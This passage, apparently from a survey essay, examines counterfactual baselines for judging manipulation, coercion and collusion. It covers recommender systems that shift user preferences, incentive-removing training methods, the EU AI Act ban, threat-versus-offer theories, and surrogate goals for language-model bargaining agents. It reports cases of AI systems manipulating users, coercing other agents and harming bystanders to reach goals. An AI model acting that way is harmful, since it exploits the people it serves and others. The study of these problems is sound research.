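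In practice, a company would have to train and evaluate its recommender on the learned model of its users. When the researchers did this, the penalised long-term recommender had a higher true score than the unpenalised one, 15.52 to 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it scored the unpenalised recommender, which steered users the most, at 7.17, more than double its true score. Real users are also more complicated than simulated ones, and the method depends on the assumed link between preferences and choices.

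The paper also estimates how a recommender has already changed a particular user, which simulating her future cannot show. Following Pearl's three steps again, it adds a second network that infers her initial preferences from her later choices, then restarts the simulation from those preferences with a different recommender.

### Cutting the path through the person

Another approach is to remove the system's reason to change people, instead of measuring how much it changes them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an "instrumental control incentive" for this purpose. An agent has one over a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

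E[U, with X as it would be under decision d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the agent's payoff, d is some decision it could make, and both averages take into account what the agent observes. Only X responds to d, and everything else follows the agent's actual decision. The video app's best plan is two rants, for an average of 1.2 views. If we keep the rants but give the viewer the mood that cookery would have left her in, the average falls to 0.6. The figures differ, so the app has an instrumental control incentive over her mood.

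Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to the payoff. In the app's diagram, the path runs from clips to mood to views. The intention test for deception is different because, as Ward and colleagues explain, intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

The path disappears if the designers reward the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of what the user likes. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model has to predict what the original user would click. If it learned from users whom earlier posts had changed, its predictions would include the effect of those posts.

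Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this remedy. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs might be an example. In training, they cut the arrows from the system's actions to the delicate variables, including indirect routes through the rest of the world. The delicate variables still affect the reward, but the training program replaces their real future values with values from a "natural distribution". The designers can choose this distribution in three ways:

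- simulate how the variables would develop if the system followed some trusted policy,
- use a rule for how they usually develop, or
- freeze them at their current values.

The action under evaluation must not affect the replacement values, or the incentive to manipulate returns. If the video app's designers freeze the viewer's mood at calm, two rants score only 0.6 and two cookery clips score 1.0, so the app no longer gains by making her angry. It will still show her rants if something else makes her angry.

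Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream. A long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts on the way, and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the person's position frozen gets no reward for trying the short path, so it has no reason to push the person and takes the long one. But if the person falls into the river anyway, the agent takes the short path.

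They also tested the method on simulated readers who become more interested in whatever topics a recommender shows them. All three natural distributions slowed the drift in readers' preferences without much loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted, as they did even under completely random recommendations. The method removes the recommender's incentive to influence readers, but its recommendations can still influence them. It therefore makes people safe only if influence without an incentive is unlikely to hurt them, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and consider hard to prove. Experiments also cannot identify the path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so designers have to estimate them in a simulator or make further assumptions.

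The method can't distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose we keep the same numbers but replace the rants with maths lessons, and the viewer's anger with an interest in maths. A beginner then has a 30% chance of finishing a lesson, which rises to 90% after one lesson, so a system that treats her interest as delicate will never give her the first lesson. Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out that a system for ordering maths exercises would be useless without an incentive to change students' beliefs. The same goes for a health chatbot that gives a smoker sound reasons to quit, because reasons also work by changing beliefs.

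Designers can avoid this by not classifying knowledge of maths as delicate. But then they have to decide which changes in a person are acceptable, and the method was meant to spare them much of that decision.

### Preferences that the system can change

Carroll and colleagues (2024) examine this difficulty with a model in which a system's actions can change a person's reward function, the rule she uses to evaluate what happens. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each further exposure +100. Over three rounds the total is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives in each round will convert him.

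The paper compares eight objectives that a designer might choose. They differ in whose preferences judge the result.

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The system may stop her from changing, or sacrifice her later self |
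| Those she would have had without the system | The system gives up on improving on natural drift, and may still influence her |
| The person's at each moment, on condition that they develop as they would have without the system | Often the system can do nothing |
| The person's now, with no regard for the future | Clickbait can still pay |
| One privileged set of preferences | Someone has to choose it |
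| Those of all her possible selves, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Often the system can do nothing |

A system that ignores changes in a person's preferences can still cause them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will encourage him to become a poet, which will make him wish he were not one.

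Planning over a shorter period also solves only part of the problem. In the video example, an app that considers only one evening at a time shows cookery, because a calm viewer is more likely to watch it. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and reduces trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will use it, while one that plans further ahead might not.

The last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, seems the most cautious, but what it permits depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means showing no videos, worth 0, the app may show two rants, because they are worth 0.6 to the viewer's calm self and 1.8 to her angry self. If inaction means a default feed of cookery, worth 1.0 to her calm self, the app may not show the rants, because they would leave her calm self worse off.

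Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence on Bob seem desirable. The lessons and the rants also share a structure, so no rule based only on the numbers can distinguish them. The difference has to come from outside the model.

### What the person would endorse on reflection

One candidate for that outside standard is what the person would want if she were well informed and had thought it over. A student would presumably endorse having learned maths, but the viewer might not endorse two evenings of anger. This baseline allows for beneficial change more easily than the others do. In the 2024 paper's terms, it is a privileged set of preferences. The paper's two examples are a person's preferences corrected for cognitive biases and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would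 want if they knew more and thought better.

But nobody can observe the idealised person, and real people may never be able to reach her state of mind. Someone has to decide what information she gets, which biases to remove and how long she reflects. Those choices can determine the verdict, so two analysts can easily disagree about what she would endorse.

Asking the actual person is more practical, but the answer depends on when we ask. Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up eating badly but truly content. She would approve if we asked her now, though she would have been horrified if we had asked her beforehand. Her later approval is poor evidence because the influence in question produced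 it.

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues suggested that platforms ask users in advance what they want, such as how much time to spend on Facebook next month, and perhaps ask afterwards whether they approve of any change. Requiring approval at both times would protect Alice, but it would also prevent a therapist from challenging Charlie's habits of thought if he doesn't yet see anything wrong with them. A more workable rule is to ask for consent to the kind of influence rather than to its result. A person can sensibly ask someone to teach her or challenge her thinking without knowing what she will conclude. Platforms would still have a conflict of interest in asking these questions, since some users want to spend less time on the platforms.

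### Which accounts of manipulation need a counterfactual?

Philosophers have mostly tried to define manipulation by how it works, not by the difference it makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

**Bypassing reason.** If subliminal advertising worked as people imagine, it would change what someone bought without involving her reasoning. To show this, we would have to trace how the message affected her, but we would not need to know what she ought to have bought. Few real cases are so extreme, so some philosophers instead define manipulation as hidden influence. Alan Strudler's version contains a counterfactual, because it says the manipulator's method works only if the target doesn't know about it. The baseline is the same person under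 the same influence, but aware of it. This fits the viewer, who might have turned off the rants if she had known that the app was trying to make her angry. The account has trouble with nagging and guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulation although the target can hardly fail to notice them.

**Trickery.** *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential. On this account, to manipulate someone is to try to make her violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. The man in the plane-crash example manipulates his friend if he thinks her fear ought to match the real risk and tries to make it greater. The baseline is how he thinks she ought to think and feel, not how she would have thought and felt without him. Because trying is enough, he manipulates her even if she was going to cancel her flight anyway. *Interpersonal Manipulation*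 agrees that the account handles many standard cases but argues that it fails.

The encyclopedia's examples include Irving, who lets his friend Tonya know that he will sulk or end the friendship if she doesn't do what he wants. To say that he is pressuring her, we have to compare her options with those she would have had if he had not interfered. An account of manipulation as pressure therefore needs a counterfactual about her situation, as accounts of coercion do, even if we never ask what she would have chosen.

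An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes a definition by Gregory Whitfield that uses another baseline, the manipulator's belief about the other person's will. On this definition, a manipulator tries to make her will or do something other than what he believes she wills, by methods that hide his intentions. He could therefore manipulate her even if he had misread her and she already wanted what he wanted.

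Framing is a hard case for any baseline that removes the influence. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon has to say one or the other, or at least say one first, so there is no unframed choice to compare with. Some writers conclude that choosing a frame deliberately is not manipulative. The encyclopedia replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. It is more useful to compare what the patient would choose under each frame. If she would choose the operation under either, the surgeon's wording made no difference to her decision, whatever he intended.

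We can often say that someone tried to manipulate another person without knowing what she would otherwise have done. We need that counterfactual to say whether he succeeded or how much harm he did. Laws often require both an improper method and an effect.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must thereby cause them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

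Suppose a lender's chatbot falsely tells a customer that its offer expires in ten minutes, and she takes out a loan that she can't repay. The article connects her decision to her impaired ability to make an informed one, so "otherwise" most naturally means that the same chatbot made the same offer without the false deadline. It could also mean that she never used the chatbot, or that she used a rival's chatbot with the same trick, but neither fits the wording well. On the first reading, the lender can't defend itself by pointing out that a competitor would have misled her too.

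The counterfactual alone would cover far too much. If the chatbot had explained the loan accurately and she had taken it for that reason, she would also have made a decision she would not otherwise have made. The conditions about technique and impairment separate manipulation from persuasion. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) accordingly treat lawful persuasion as outside the ban, along with manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. The app that shows rants for two evenings would probably fall outside the ban because significant harm is unlikely.

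The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved a draft on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply. A later listing dates the guidelines 29 July 2025. The Commission has said that it will review them regularly and that each case needs its own assessment.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. This matters for systems like the video app, which can learn to make people angry even though its designers only asked for views. It is less clear whether the ban applies when a technique changes no decision, for example if the customer would have taken the loan even without the false deadline. The word "objective" suggests that an attempt could be enough, but "thereby" suggests that the technique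 must cause a different decision.

The deadline's effect on this customer is also hard to prove, because nobody can observe what the customer would have done without it. The article covers distortion of a group's behaviour too, and evidence of that is easier to get. A randomised study could show that the false deadline led, say, 8 customers in 100 to borrow when they otherwise would not have, even if nobody could tell which 8.

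## Coercion: telling threats from offers

A threat can coerce someone without deceiving or confusing them. A woman who hands a robber her wallet usually understands her situation and picks the better of her two options. Her complaint is that both options are worse than the ones she had before he appeared, so it depends on using those earlier options as the baseline.

The same words can make a threat or an offer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, Scott Anderson notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company, whose proposal may be a life-saving offer. Since Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion", most philosophers have distinguished threats from offers by comparing each of the target's options with a baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave her worse off than the baseline. It is an offer if accepting would leave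 her better off and refusing would leave her no worse off. The robber is making a threat because anyone who refuses him gets hurt, which does not happen on a normal evening. A travel agent is making an offer, since a customer who refuses to pay gets no holiday but would not normally be given one for free. Some proposals combine a threat with an offer, such as "work for me and I'll pay you well, refuse and I'll burn your house down". Philosophers call these "throffers", and Anderson's version of the test treats them as threats.

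For Nozick, a threat is coercion only if the target gives in, at least partly to avoid what the coercer said he would do. Kiener gives the example of a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over her money out of pity. On Nozick's view, the robber has not coerced her. Nozick's account therefore needs a baseline to determine whether her options got worse, and also her reasons, to determine whether she acted because of that. Other philosophers don't require the threat to succeed, since whether someone defies it may depend only on her mood that day.

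### The slave owner's proposal

Nozick's statistical and moral baselines usually match, but they differ in his best-known example. A slave owner beats an enslaved man every morning for no reason. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the man does a certain thing.

Suppose a slave owner who beats a man every morning proposes to skip the beating if the man does something for him. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is an ordinary morning, because the man loses nothing by refusing and escapes a beating by agreeing. It is a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery, because refusing leaves him much worse off than that. When the two baselines give different answers, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The man would prefer a life without beatings, so the owner is threatening him.

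Nozick also gives the opposite case, in which a drug dealer tells an addicted regular customer to assault someone or get no more drugs from him. The dealer ought not to be selling drugs at all, so on the moral baseline the customer loses nothing by refusing. But the customer prefers the normal baseline, on which he gets his drugs, so this is a threat too.

The rule gives sensible results in both cases, but it is unclear why the recipient's preferences should determine whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. Michael Gorr argued that if preferences matter when the baselines disagree, they should also matter when the baselines agree. Anderson replies that most people would like free electricity, so by that standard a power company threatens every customer it asks to pay. Nozick's narrower rule has a milder version of this problem. If a landlord has mistakenly undercharged a tenant for years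 and now asks for the rent in the lease on pain of eviction, the rule counts this as a threat, because the tenant prefers the years of low rent as the baseline. Since people prefer whichever baseline is better for them, the rule tends to classify proposals as threats.

### A protection racket

A shop earns 10 a week when nobody disturbs it and 6 when vandals break its windows. A gang broke them last week and now proposes to stop in return for a weekly payment of 3, which would leave the owner with 7. If she refuses, the gang will keep breaking the windows and she will earn 6.

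| Baseline | Shop earns | Refusing leaves the shop | The proposal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | 6 | no worse off | an offer |
| The gang's absence | 10 | 4 worse off | a threat |
| The gang's absence, with a rival gang ready to move in | 6 | no worse off | an offer |
| The gang leaves the shop's property alone, as it ought to | 10 | 4 worse off | a threat |

The shop's earnings last week are the easiest baseline to measure, but also the hardest to defend, because the gang had already reduced them. Under this baseline, the gang could break the shop's windows for a week and then demand money to stop, and the demand would count as an offer because paying would leave the owner better off than last week.

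The gang's absence is a better baseline, but it fails if a rival would have broken the windows instead. Richens and colleagues dealt with this problem, that of the second robber, by keeping the backup cause idle, as it was in reality. If the rival is kept idle, the baseline returns to 10 and the proposal is again a threat.

Now suppose that strangers have been breaking the shop's windows, and a security firm proposes to keep the strangers away for the same fee. The shop again earns 6 if it refuses and 7 if it pays. But it would also earn 6 without the firm, so the firm is making an offer. We can distinguish the firm from the gang by comparing these outcomes with what the shop would earn if the proposer were absent, but not by comparing them with last week. The moral baseline also distinguishes them if we ask what each owes the shop. The gang has a duty not to break the windows, whereas the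 firm did not break them and owes nobody free protection.

### Wertheimer's baseline and the charge of circularity

Wertheimer, the most prominent defender of a moralised baseline, proposes a two-part test. A proposal is a threat if the person making it will make the recipient worse off than she ought to be if she refuses, often by violating her rights. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener illustrates the second part with two examples. A threat to trample your flowers does not give you enough reason to kill a person, but a threat to cut off your arm may give you enough reason to damage a car.

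According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted that different baselines suit different questions. He thought a moralised baseline was needed to decide whether coercion was wrong and whether it reduced the victim's responsibility for what she did.

Critics reply that defining coercion as making a wrongful proposal is circular. We want to say that the gang wrongs the shopkeeper when it takes her money because it coerces her. But under this definition, we must already know that the gang is wronging her before we can call it coercion.

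The reply fails in the shop's case because there are two wrongs, and only one depends on the other. Breaking the windows would be wrong even if the gang wanted nothing, since the windows belong to the shop. Taking the money is wrong because the owner pays only to prevent the damage. The charge is stronger when people disagree about what the parties owed each other to begin with. Defenders and critics of capitalism have long argued about whether it coerces workers, and both sides thought the answer would help show whether capitalism was just. Zimmerman, in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), objects that on a moralised definition they would first have to settle what is just, and the word "coercion" would then add nothing to the argument.

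Blackmail poses a different problem for moralised views. Suppose a man threatens to report a woman's crimes unless she joins a clinical trial. He is entitled to report them, and she has no right to his silence. Some defenders of moralised views therefore add a rule that a proposal is also illegitimate if it ties a lawful act to an improper demand. This rule covers blackmail, but it doesn't rely on the comparison with a baseline.

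A moralised baseline also implies that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" does not coerce the gunman, because the gunman has no right to keep aiming the gun. Political philosophers usually want to say that the officer coerces him justifiably. For them, a more useful baseline is the situation the gunman would be in without the officer.

### Accounts that try to do without a baseline

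Harry Frankfurt's theory has two stages, and the first uses a baseline, although Anderson's encyclopedia entry lists the theory among those without one. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), from the same course as the handout on Wertheimer, explains that Frankfurt rejected the normal course of events as the baseline because a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than before without threatening them. Frankfurt instead compared the proposal with what would have happened if the person making it had never intervened. But withholding a benefit can still be a threat when the recipient depends on that person, needs the benefit to avoid a serious loss, and faces an unfair price for it. This explains the drug dealer case without appealing to the customer's preferences, but it again requires a moral judgment, about whether the price is unfair.

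In the later and more influential stage, Frankfurt asks what the threat does to the victim's will. A person with an uncontrollable terror of bees may do whatever will save him from a sting, even if he thinks the sting would be the lesser evil. For Frankfurt, he is coerced because he would have given in regardless of what he thought best. This test does not require comparing outcomes, but it is still counterfactual because it depends on what he would have done had he judged differently. It excludes a shopkeeper who pays the gang after calmly working out that paying is better for her than refusing. Frankfurt would say that she acted under duress, which he distinguishes from coercion. An offer of fame can also be coercive if it moves someone who cannot resist it and does not want to be the sort of person it moves.

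Anderson's own theory focuses on the coercer instead. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, he notes that theories focused on the victim typically need a baseline, because they explain coercion by how her situation changes. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) defines coercion by the power to enforce a decision about what someone else will do. Force and violence, or threats of them, are the standard examples, and the coercer must create an imbalance of power or use an existing one. The gang qualifies, whatever happened last week, because it can break windows whenever it likes and the shopkeeper cannot stop it.

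An advantage of this approach is that it covers standing threats. The criminal law coerces people even if no one can identify a burglary it prevented. But Anderson describes enforcement as the ability to "constrain, disable, harm or undermine" someone's capacity to act, and each of these verbs implies a comparison with how that person would otherwise have been. The comparison is easy when the coercer ties someone to a chair, which may be why it goes unnoticed, but it is harder when the coercer's power is economic.

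Mitchell Berman suggests a simpler test for wrongful coercion, which is whether carrying out the threat would be wrong. It classes the gang's threat as wrongful without any figures for the shop's earnings, but it depends on a moral judgement just as much as Wertheimer's baseline does.

### Threats in bargaining

Game theorists asked instead how a threat can work when carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a threat as a commitment to do something one would prefer not to do when the time came. He observed that people who make a promise have to follow through on it if it succeeds in changing the other person's behavior, whereas those who make a threat have to follow through only if it fails.

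In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500, and she says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. The threat costs her nothing if he pays, but if he refuses, she must either lose $500 or back down. If Bob cares only about his expected wealth, he should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she will press the button, because a 10% chance of losing $10,000 is an expected loss of $1,000. Alice can therefore profit from a threat that Bob thinks she probably won't carry out.

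The mathematician John Nash had already shown how a threat can matter even if nobody ever carries it out. His original theory of bargaining took as given what each side would get if they failed to agree. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended it to cases in which threats play a part, so that the players influence this "disagreement point" themselves. Suppose that Ann and Ben have 10 to divide and can split it in any way they like. In Nash's solution, they choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. Here this gives each of them their disagreement payoff plus half of whatever remains:

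Ann's share = (10 + Ann's disagreement payoff − Ben's disagreement payoff) / 2

If Ann and Ben both get 0 without a deal, each receives 5 of the 10. Suppose Ann can commit to an act that, if talks fail, leaves her with −1 and Ben with −5. Her share rises to (10 − 1 + 5)/2 = 7, and Ben's falls to 3, because the act would hurt him more than her. If Ben can commit to a reply that would lower his payoff by a further 2 and hers by a further 4, the disagreement point becomes (−5, −7), and Ann gets 6 and Ben 4.

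When Ann uses a threat to get 7 and Ben gets 3, an observer sees only a deal in which both sides gain, because Ben would have had 0 with no deal and no threat. The observer would have to know that they would otherwise have split the money evenly to see that the threat cost him 2. So the harm done by a threat depends on a baseline of bargaining without threats, and not just on the baseline of no bargain.

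The split alone does not reveal a threat either. Suppose Ann makes no threat but has another job lined up that would pay her 4. The disagreement point is then (4, 0), her share is (10 + 4)/2 = 7, and Ben again gets 3. Few people would say that she coerced him by having another option. The two cases differ in what Ann would want to do after the talks had failed. She would gladly take the other job, but she would not want to pay 1 to make Ben lose 5, so only a commitment to do the latter is a threat by Schelling's definition.

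### Refusing threats but accepting trades

The owner can deal with threats by adopting a policy of never giving in to them. If vandalism costs the gang 1 and it knows that the shop will never pay, it does better to leave the shop alone, and the shop earns 10. But the owner does not want to turn away the security firm, or a supplier who will deliver only if she pays him. She therefore needs a rule for telling threats from trades, and if a computer program bargains for her, the rule must be precise enough for the program to run.

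Stuart Armstrong, who has written several posts on this problem, sets out such a rule in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The extorter can leave the default alone or make a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if she resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or does not. This is extortion if:

- her surrender is the best outcome for the extorter,
- surrendering is worse for her than the default,
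- carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than not doing so, and worse than the default, and
- it is also worse for her than the default.

If the default is undisturbed trading, the racket meets every condition. The owner gets 7 if she surrenders and 6 if she resists, both less than the default of 10, and the gang loses 1 if it has to break the windows. If the default is last week's situation, surrendering makes her better off, so the same proposal is a trade.

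Armstrong thinks that disputes over the default are the main reason extortion is hard to identify. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans' default was that Cuba had no nuclear missiles, while the Soviets' was that a country could put missiles on its allies' territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. In a harder case, one person has only food and another has only water, and both will die if they do not trade. If the default is that both die, any terms count as a trade, however greedy. If the default is that both survive, someone who threatens to walk away is an extorter, but they would not both survive without a deal.

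He suggests that having an agreed default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their plans once they know what it is. That is reasonable for firms that deal with each other every year, but it would do little to help the enslaved man, even though his owner's custom is well known.

Someone choosing a refusal policy could instead use a baseline that follows from Schelling's definition, namely what the other side would do if it knew she would never give in. A gang that wants only money would then leave her shop alone, so the baseline is 10 and she should refuse. A gang that enjoys breaking windows would break them anyway, so the baseline is 6 and she may as well pay and keep 7. This baseline helps her decide when to refuse, but it is a poor guide to blame because it classes the more vicious gang's demand as an offer.

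The answer also depends on whether other targets or other extorters are watching. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong imagines an extorter with twenty targets. Suppose the gang collects 3 from each shop that pays. If it smashes up one shop that resists, at a cost of 1, and the other nineteen then pay, the gang is 56 ahead. It may even want one shop to resist. Knowing that one owner will never pay therefore no longer keeps the gang away, and that owner earns 6. If the gang knew that none of the twenty would ever pay, each would earn 10. The incentives reverse when one target faces many possible extorters, as with a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists, because each payment would encourage others to try and each extorter has no other victims to impress.

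When there are many extortionists and many targets, several patterns of behaviour can be stable. We must then specify which pattern would have held before we can say what would have happened if one target had refused.

Threats to walk away from a deal work differently, because people are free to avoid whoever makes them. Someone who wrecks one deal to get better terms in the next will get fewer offers. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that such threats had worked for a giant retailer that buys only from suppliers who offer cut-rate prices. Armstrong answered that this case is closer to extortion, because a small supplier with only one possible buyer will go out of business if that buyer refuses. The commenter disagreed, arguing that the retailer loses nothing by refusing if it can find another adequate supplier.

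### Surrogate goals

A refusal policy can end badly if the other side carries out its threats anyway. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes reducing this harm by giving an agent an extra goal that is meaningless in itself, so that threats will target it instead of anything that matters. Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published the earliest account a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

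*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates surrogate goals with an example. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for his business. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. The paper calls this the default threat, and defines it as a threat to do something that harms Bob and that Alice would otherwise have no interest in doing. Bob then makes his agent care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out this surrogate threat, Bob loses nothing.

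Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $300 in sales, and the agent refuses such demands 40% of the time. Without the surrogate goal, Bob's expected loss from threats that Alice carries out is 0.4 × 300 = $120. With it, he loses nothing from such threats, and Alice still gets what she wants 60% of the time. Alice would go back to the advertisements if the agent gave in less often to threats of burning money, and Bob would lose more markets if it gave in more often. The agent therefore has to respond to a surrogate threat as it would have responded to the default threat, and that counterfactual response is the baseline.

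Oesterheld and colleagues tried to produce this match in language models, using 101 scenarios that each contained a default threat and an equally costly surrogate. They compared four methods. A plain instruction in the prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning (further training on examples) or a procedure with three steps:

1. Ask the model whether the message contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, have the model rewrite it as the corresponding default threat.
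3. Give the rewritten message to the model in a fresh context, with no mention of surrogate goals, and use its answer.

The separate contexts matter because a model that knew it was facing a surrogate threat might refuse more readily, since the user would not really be harmed. If the model does the first two steps perfectly, its response must match the baseline. A fourth method added fine-tuning for the translation step. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's behavior elsewhere. The researchers tested for side effects with pointless threats and with situations in which money might burn without any threat, because an agent that rushed to prevent every such loss would have taken the surrogate goal too literally.

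So an agent with a surrogate goal must still recognise a threat, but it need not decide whether giving in is right. The model in these tests could only give in or refuse, which is simpler than a real negotiation. Threats may be harder to recognise when the other side does not announce its terms. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of language-model agents that press other agents for approval, demonstrative punishment was the most common coercive technique, ahead of conditional threats. An agent that punishes first and then proposes to stop is in the same position as the gang when it has already been breaking windows for a week.

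Baumann raises the further difficulty, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, that either side may not know how attractive a threat against the surrogate goal is compared with one against the original goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on safe Pareto improvements (2026) partly addresses this by allowing an exchange rate between the two kinds of threat. A target is "concession-equivalent" at a given ratio if, for every demand, it is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible ordinary threat that would cost the threatener that many times as much to carry out. At a ratio of 1.1, threatening to burn $100 would work as well on Bob's agent as threatening to spend $110 on advertisements. The extra 10% would compensate Alice for the risk that the agent does not really care about burnt money.

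### What the agent would have demanded

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a term introduced in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). In the paper, people have representatives play a game for them, and by default tell the representatives to play it as well as they can. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to these instructions that leaves every side at least as well off, however the representatives would have played. Another example is an agreement to simulate a war if talks break down and abide by the result, instead of fighting a real one.

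The comparison assumes that nobody raises their demands because conflict has become cheaper. People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and an agent that expects only a simulated war may likewise ask for more. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions that another party might insist on before it takes part:

- **Participation independence.** The agent demands what it would have demanded if the other party had not taken part.
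- **Foreknowledge independence.** The agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other party would not take part.

Suppose an agent would ask for 50% of a resource if it expected a real war over any disagreement, but asks everyone for 60% because most of its rivals have agreed to simulated wars. It treats participants and non-participants alike, so it satisfies participation independence. But a non-participant who also wants 50% now faces a real war that the two would otherwise have avoided. Foreknowledge independence rules out the higher demand. The difference between the two conditions resembles Hammond and colleagues' distinction between changing something after agents have chosen their policies and changing something they know about when they choose.

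The Center considers it an open question whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. The example suggests that it better protects anyone outside the agreement but is harder to check. Agents that can read each other's programs can see how a program would respond to a rival that had not taken part, but not what its designers would have asked for if they had never heard of simulated wars. One possible solution is to give an AI system its surrogate goal before it makes any demands and then leave all the bargaining to it. The system would care about the threats its demands provoked, and other parties would only have to verify that it had the goal.

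## Collusion in markets: prices compared with competition

Customers of a cartel usually see only a price. The sellers need not threaten or mislead them, and may never even have spoken to each other. Anyone who objects to the price has to compare it with what the sellers would have charged if they had competed. Economists often measure the difference with a profit-gain index:

index = (observed profit − one-shot Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − one-shot Nash profit)

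The one-shot Nash profit, which serves as the competitive profit, is what a firm earns in a Nash equilibrium when the firms meet only once. The monopoly profit is a firm's share of the most the firms could earn together. The index is 0 if the firms earn only the competitive profit and 1 if they collude perfectly.

### Two firms and one demand curve

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. If one firm produces 4 units, the other earns q × (8 − q) by producing q units, which is highest when q is also 4. In the Nash equilibrium, each therefore produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. A monopolist would produce 6 units and charge 6, for a total profit of 36, or 18 per firm. If the actual price is 5, each firm sells 3.5 units and earns 17.5, so the index is (17.5 − 16)/(18 −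 16) = 0.75.

If the competitive ideal is instead a price equal to cost, baseline profit is zero and the same 17.5 is 97% of the maximum.

| Price | Profit per firm | Index with the one-shot Nash baseline | Index with price equal to cost as the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, two firms that compete as hard as their own interests allow look like a cartel. But price equal to cost is the right one-shot benchmark for a different kind of competition, called Bertrand competition, in which firms post prices and every customer buys from the cheaper one. Each firm then has a reason to undercut the other until the price reaches cost. An analyst therefore has to know how the firms compete as well as what customers will pay.

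The index also measures the sellers' gain, which can differ a lot from the customers' loss. Raising the price from 5 to 6 adds only 0.5 to each firm's profit but costs customers 6.5 in total.

### Why assume that the firms meet only once?

Real firms usually compete repeatedly, so they can punish each other. Suppose each firm produces 3 units, which keeps the price at 6, and will switch to 4 units for good if the other ever produces more. A firm that cheats does best by producing 4.5 units, which earns it 20.25 once and then 16 instead of 18 in every later period. Cheating is unprofitable if the firm values a dollar of profit next period at more than about 53 cents today. Firms that are patient enough can sustain any price between 4 and 6 this way as an equilibrium of the repeated game.

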